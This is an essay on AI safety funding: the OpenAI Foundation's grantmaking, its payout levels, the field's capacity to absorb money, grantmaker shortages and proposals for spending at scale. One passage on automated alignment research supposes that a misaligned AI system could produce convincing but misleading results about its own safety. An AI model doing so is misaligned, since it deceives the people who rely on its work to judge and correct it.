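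A second large funder would help with this. In the basic scenario, Coefficient's share would fall to 52%, and a group that Coefficient turned down could apply elsewhere. Few other new funders have offered that alternative. In July, the compiler of an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

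A second funder adds diversity only if it judges grants independently. The Foundation has already hired from Coefficient and Schmidt, and if its safety staff also come from existing funders, they may favor the same groups for the same reasons. Its two leaders with the most direct experience of alignment, Zaremba and Christiano, both come from OpenAI. They might disagree with Coefficient more often, but many of their assumptions may come from OpenAI, whose models need testing.

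If other donors gave less as the Foundation gave more, the field could become more fragile. Suppose the Foundation gave $1.25 billion a year and other donors cut their giving by half that amount, from $1.6 billion to $975 million. AI safety would have about $2.2 billion a year, much more than now. If the Foundation then stopped because OpenAI's shares had crashed or a new board preferred medicine, the field would lose 56% of its money at once. It would have about 40% less than before the Foundation arrived, at least until the other donors came back.

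Foreign aid shows how hard it is to replace a dominant funder. Berger estimates that the US government cut its aid by about $40 billion a year in 2025, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. In the essay on AI philanthropy that Berger was discussing, Ransohoff estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic money might add a similar amount to charity each year. Even if all of that money went to aid, it would only roughly replace what was cut.

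A large funder can also change which questions people study. In the 2000s the Gates Foundation became the dominant private funder of malaria research. Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria program, complained in a memo that this dominance risked stifling disagreement among scientists, The New York Times reported in February 2008. He wrote that leading researchers' funding had become so closely linked that independent reviewers were hard to find. In one dispute, Gates-backed scientists supported giving babies routine doses of malaria medicine, but Kochi thought the evidence didn't yet justify it.

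Kochi was defending his own agency's influence, and he may have been wrong about the treatment, which the WHO recommended for parts of Africa in 2010. He may still have been right about the reviewers. The money also paid for work that others had neglected. Berger supports such philanthropy because the people who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in US elections or pay drug companies enough to develop one. A dominant funder can leave a field much better off and still make the people in it somewhat less able to notice the funder's mistakes.

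AI safety could be more vulnerable to this, because researchers have no equivalent of a malaria trial to show that the main funder had backed the wrong idea. The Foundation's plans for model safety emphasize testing, industry standards and basic research, while Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. If the Foundation paid for 44% of the field, more of its ambitious young researchers would probably learn to test models than to design ways of stopping them. That could happen even if the Foundation never rejected a proposal because it might hurt OpenAI.

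The Foundation could limit its influence by letting other people choose some of the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, which they can spend on urgent projects without waiting for the next grant round. With $313 million a year, the Foundation could give 40 people nearly $8 million each. Dividing the money among people who already review grants for one another would add few new opinions, so the Foundation would have to look outside that group.

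## Whether AI safety work can use billions well, and how fast

More money for AI safety helps only if people can turn it into useful work. Some critics want the Foundation to give away tens of billions of dollars a year, but the field's largest funder says it can't hire enough people to choose grants for the money it already has.

### The argument for tens of billions a year

In March 2026, the day after the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the coming year, David Manheim argued in *$1 billion is not enough* that everyone should find this far too little. He considered three possible futures for OpenAI and thought each was a reason to give faster.

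If OpenAI grows steadily, the Foundation's shares, which Manheim valued at over $150 billion, will gain much more than 5% a year. The Foundation could then give away tens of billions a year and still get richer. If OpenAI builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, donations will matter much less once it has cured cancer and ended poverty. A board that expects AGI within five years should therefore plan to spend everything within a decade. If AI shares crash, the Foundation would have done better to sell while the price was high. Manheim said he would be satisfied if the Foundation gave away its pledged $25 billion within two years.

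The risk of a crash is a reason to sell shares, but the Foundation could keep the proceeds in government bonds until it found good grants. Selling would also take time. The company's own autumn funding round may raise $20 billion in total, so it would be hard to find buyers for that much of the Foundation's stock every year.

Michael Townsend, replying to Manheim, said a foundation that expects rapid growth should wait, because many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. Manheim answered that giving $20 billion a year would use up only about 13% of the eventual fortune, and that $15 trillion would be even harder to spend well. But the 13% counts only the first gift. At Townsend's growth rate, six yearly gifts starting now would reduce the final sum by about 25%. That rate is extreme, since a $15 trillion stake implies a company worth around $60 trillion, roughly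 half the world's annual output.

Whether to wait depends on how fast the shares grow and how fast the work loses value. Suppose the shares grow by a fraction $g$ each year, and a dollar of safety work does a fraction $d$ less good if it comes a year later. Waiting a year is better when

$$(1 + g)(1 - d) > 1.$$

If the shares grow 20% and the loss is 30%, the result is 0.84, so the Foundation should give now. If the shares double instead, the result is 1.4, and waiting is better even for urgent work. But the formula works only if the field could use the larger sum equally well a year later, which is unlikely if the field has no money to hire and train people in the meantime.

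Manheim's argument is most convincing for a board that expects superintelligence soon. Tobias Häberli, another commenter, wrote that Altman clearly expected AGI soon but that the other directors' views were less clear. Manheim replied that if the directors doubted AGI was near, they would be irresponsible to let Altman keep making ever larger bets on scaling up AI. Christiano, who thinks AI could take over AI research within months or years, has since joined the board.

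Manheim also assumes that the company would share the benefits of superintelligence without help from its main charitable shareholder. If it didn't, the Foundation's stake might be one of the few ways to spread them, which is a reason for the Foundation to keep some of its shares.

Even if Manheim is right about the pace, his argument doesn't favor spending on AI safety. He thinks alignment is the company's job, and that the Foundation should demand the work without having to pay for it. He suggests quick grants to GiveWell, GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor people) and Coefficient Giving.

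Häberli mainly objected that a new foundation can't direct billions well in its first year. Coefficient directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first exceeded $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Manheim replied that the Foundation was already in its second year and could give through other funders while it hired its own staff. Giving through other funders works only if they have staff to spare, and Manheim himself wrote that another $10 billion a year "would certainly stretch" Coefficient's capacity.

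### What a 5% rule would require

The 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at UCLA, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization, which some commentators thought had turned it into a private foundation.

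The rule is still a useful yardstick for the Foundation's $1 billion a year:

| Value of the Foundation's holding | $1 billion as a share | 5% a year | Time to give $25 billion at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140.2 billion (shares only, end of 2025) | 0.7% | $7.0 billion | 3.6 years |
| $167 billion (with rights to more shares) | 0.6% | $8.4 billion | 3 years |
| $275 billion (low estimate at the November 2026 valuation) | 0.4% | $13.8 billion | 1.8 years |

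A payout of 0.6% is very low for a foundation, but most of the Foundation's wealth is on paper and its grantmaking staff is new. The $1 billion announcement was partly about hiring, and Beaty reported that the Foundation also pledged to build up its capacity as a funder. The same rate would be much harder to defend in 2029.

Häberli suggested a public target, such as giving 5% of assets by 2028. Going from $1 billion in 2026 to $8.4 billion in 2028 would mean nearly tripling the budget two years in a row. Coefficient's AI safety commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so growth at that speed is possible. But Coefficient had a decade of experience and many grantees whose budgets it could increase.

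A 5% target wouldn't require AI safety to absorb billions either. If AI Resilience funding were split equally among its areas, model safety would get 3.7% of the total payout, or about $310 million out of $8.4 billion.

### Researchers, managers and ideas

A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can use before the results per dollar fall sharply. For AI safety, this depends on the supply of researchers, managers, research ideas, computing power and grantmakers. These have to grow together, because more computing power doesn't help if there are too few researchers to use it. The field has also never handled sums as large as those Manheim has in mind. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) estimates that philanthropists had given it less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

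Many people want to become AI safety researchers. MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with experienced mentors, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 program and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, typically accepts about 3%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships this year. That could be more than the number who already work in the field full-time, which one forum commenter put at about 1,400, though a grantmaker at Coefficient thought this was too low.

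Paying for more training places wouldn't automatically produce more good researchers. In the final stage of MATS selection, mentors considered 804 people and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers, which left only 63 ranked applicants, so a program twice as large would have needed more mentors or lower standards. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

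Training is cheap, too. For its autumn program, MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks, not counting housing, meals and travel. MATS now runs three programs a year. If it admitted all 2,203 applicants each time, stipends and computing would cost about $200 million a year, less than a quarter of what the Foundation approved in 2026.

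Experienced people are much scarcer. Because few senior researchers have time to supervise newcomers, organizations look for junior staff who can already work on their own, and they turn away many who would be useful with some guidance. Research managers are particularly hard to find, although they don't have to be brilliant researchers. Senior operations staff, who run hiring and finances, are also scarce, and a laboratory without them may be unable to grow even when it has the money.

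High salaries could attract some of these people. The Counterfactual proposes paying senior researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year, so $1 billion would employ 1,000 to 2,000 of them for a year. Nobody knows how many would leave AI companies for that pay, especially since a few star researchers have received packages worth $250 million. But hiring even 100 good supervisors would let fellowships and laboratories take on many more of the people they now reject.

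The best evidence on research ideas comes from the UK-run Alignment Project. In its first round, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants went to work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One project aims to make the results of AI training easier to predict.

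Reviewers thought the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals were worth a full application, so some of them probably deserved money. The fund's £27 million limits the average grant to £450,000. At that average, funding all 41 would cost about £18 million, and funding all 800 applications would cost about £360 million, or roughly $480 million. Existing proposals would therefore use only a small part of the Foundation's wealth, though researchers might propose larger projects if they knew more money was available.

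### Are there too few grantmakers?

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued in May that a shortage of grantmakers is the main thing keeping the money from being spent (writing as lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). He wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money usually goes unspent for another year. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to make the job sound important.

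But Coefficient Giving has acted as if the shortage is real. In January 2026 it closed its open call for AI governance proposals and moved staff toward finding gaps in the field themselves. Muehlhauser said Coefficient would have preferred to do both. When Coefficient then advertised for grantmakers, it extended the deadline because too few people had applied. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, says other major funders have also told it that a lack of staff limits their giving.

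Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes chooses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't see why this should leave good organizations short of money. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo Research. The fund brings in temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two investigating and then give away millions, and he wondered why Coefficient couldn't do the same.

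Muehlhauser answered that organizations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want money from other donors so that they don't depend on Coefficient, some would spend extra money on projects below Coefficient's standard, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to review them. He added that most of his new staff's time would go into planning strategy and creating organizations, which takes far longer than answering applications. To create an organization, Coefficient chooses a gap in the field, looks for a founder and helps the new group get started.

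Marcus Abramovitch was skeptical for a different reason. AI safety has an estimated 1,400 people and about 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which doesn't look like much work when many grants are renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could join the field if they had funding. Abramovitch answered that the field might then need more people doing research and fewer choosing grants.

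Both sides are partly right, but they were mostly arguing about sums far below what Manheim wants. Temporary grantmakers can handle Alexander's five grants, which would cost $50 million, or 0.03% of the Foundation's reported wealth. If a full-time grantmaker moves $30 million to $100 million a year, a $5 billion annual safety budget would need 50 to 167 of them, compared with the 30 to 60 now in the entire field.

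Funders can also give away more money with the grantmakers they have. Julian Hazell, who moved from Coefficient to the Astralis Foundation, thinks funders already investigate AI safety grants less thoroughly than they did a year ago. A few very large grants, such as the $160 million that Coefficient gave Resolution, take less staff time per dollar, though a mistake then wastes more money. Training helps over a longer period, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a program in which trainees investigate grants and talk to potential grantees under a Coefficient mentor.

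### Proposals for spending on a large scale

People who want to spend billions on AI safety mostly propose uses other than research grants. The Counterfactual favors media and political work because film studios, advertisers and campaign staff already know how to use large budgets. Pathways AI wants the Foundation to create organizations and to use its wealth as a financial guarantee. The table compares these and several other ways to spend the money.

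| Proposal | What the money buys | Cost | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media | Films, advertising, polls and coalitions | $200–300 million for a blockbuster; $10 million for a Super Bowl ad | Reaching people may not change laws |
| New institutes | Founders, staff and their first years of work | About $500 million a year for 50 groups at $10 million each | Experienced leaders are scarce |
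| Prizes | Solutions to important technical problems | $1 billion or more each, if someone wins | Judges have to define a solution |
| Reinsurance | A guarantee for companies that insure against AI disasters | Billions in reserve, perhaps mostly unspent | Nobody can price the risk well |
| Computing for outside researchers | Experiments on larger models | About $134 million a year for 1,400 people at MATS's rate | Researchers need time and skill to use it |
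| Security | Defenses for hospitals, utilities and laboratories | $5 billion for 5,000 hospitals at $1 million each | Most of it is outside AI safety in the narrow sense |
| Automated alignment research | Computing for AI systems that do research | Potentially billions | People still have to check the results |

The Counterfactual proposes using media to turn mild support for AI regulation into pressure on politicians. It cites a 2026 poll in which only 24% of voters rated AI as important, compared with 84% for the cost of living. But a documentary about AI risk with an Oscar-winning director earned only $713,480 in US cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. *The Social Dilemma*, about social media, reached 100 million households because Netflix promoted it to its subscribers. This suggests that distribution matters more than production budgets, so a funder could spend $300 million on a film and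 still reach few people. The OpenAI Foundation would also be an odd sponsor for a campaign against AI companies.

For new organizations, Pathways AI suggests copying venture studios, investment firms that think up companies and then recruit founders. One of them, Sutter Hill, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. But it could put much of that into growing companies that already had customers, whereas most AI safety groups will never have paying customers on that scale. Muehlhauser says the field needs dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialized auditors and technology for verifying international agreements. These look like good uses of money, but as the table shows, even 50 of them would cost far less than $1 billion a year.

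Prizes avoid the shortage of grantmakers, because nobody has to choose a winner in advance. They work best when success is easy to recognize, as with a mathematical proof. No test can yet show that a very capable AI system will stay under human control, so a $1 billion alignment prize could go to an impressive method that later fails. A prize also pays nothing until the work is finished, so poorer teams would need grants to enter.

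Pathways AI's proposed reinsurer would help commercial insurers cover hospitals, utilities and local governments against attacks or accidents involving AI. This could tie up billions without much grantmaking. Insurance can compensate for harms like a cyberattack on a hospital, but not for humanity losing control of AI. Pathways AI also proposes advance market commitments, contracts in which a funder promises to buy a product once someone develops it. Like prizes, they need a clear description of success, so they would suit a new vaccine better than alignment.

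Computing power is the easiest thing to buy in large quantities. Supplying 1,400 people at ten times MATS's rate per person would cost about $1.3 billion a year. But researchers might run bigger experiments without having better ideas. If the Foundation bought the computing power from OpenAI, the grants would also add to the company's revenue.

Security work could absorb the most money soon, because so many institutions need better protection. But experts are scarce, and few programs train people for AI security. A charity should be careful about paying to protect AI companies' own models from theft, since the companies have good reasons to pay for that themselves.

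Automated alignment research could change these limits more than anything else. If AI systems could do most of the research, a funder could pay for more of it without waiting for new researchers to train. Muehlhauser wrote that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to fully automate AI research within a year or two. People would still have to check the work, and a misaligned system might produce convincing but misleading results about its own safety. The possibility is still a reason to save some of the money, and keeping some OpenAI shares is a reasonable way to do that because they would probably be worth a lot in a future where AI can do research.

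Admitting every MATS applicant, funding every proposal to the Alignment Project, starting 50 new groups and giving 1,400 people computing at MATS's rate would cost about $1.3 billion a year. This total for the more ordinary options is a rough ceiling for the near future. Much of the money would go to weak applicants and weak ideas, so the amount the field could use well is probably lower. Larger experiments, high salaries for senior staff or automated research could raise that amount. For now, AI safety in the narrow sense could probably use several hundred million dollars a year from the Foundation, but not tens of billions.

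### Can health use the money faster?

Some health and poverty work can take in money much faster than AI safety can. Charities that hand out cash are the extreme case, since giving $1,000 each to 10 million poor families would use $10 billion. Medical research also has far more laboratories, managers and reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had a budget of about $47 billion in 2024, so another $1 billion would have increased it by about 2%. The same $1 billion would raise this year's expected giving to AI safety ($1.6 billion, according to Manifund's figures) by more than 60%.

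The Foundation's own grants show that large sums can be easier to spend on health than on AI safety. Its $100 million commitment to hepatitis C care is nearly three times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and it went to an existing network of health organizations. But health money can be hard to spend too, as CTD Commons found when it tried to buy the files of failed drug programs.

The health options that could spend money fastest also have problems. Cash transfers and malaria nets may fall outside the Foundation's legal purpose. Manheim guessed that GiveWell could spend ten times as much if it accepted a cost of $6,000 per life saved instead of $5,000, but he gave no data. GiveWell has also warned that rapid growth could worsen its results.

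One reason to give health more of the early money is that a good clinic can use it now, while an alignment laboratory may still need to find a director. At a 5% payout, the Foundation could spend $1.3 billion a year on AI safety and still have about $7 billion for everything else, so the causes wouldn't compete much for money, though they would compete more for the board's attention.

This is a bad reason to postpone safety work, though. A health program that can use $1 billion at short notice will still be able to use it in 2029. AI safety will be able to use much more in 2029 only if someone trains managers, starts organizations and hires grantmakers now. *We need unhobbled donors* also argues for giving early, because the coming wave of AI philanthropy will arrive slowly and unevenly. The essay is aimed at individuals and small funders, but the Foundation could also act before most of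 Anthropic's donors are free to sell their shares. A few hundred million dollars could prepare the field to use billions, but the Foundation will miss that chance if it waits until the field is ready.
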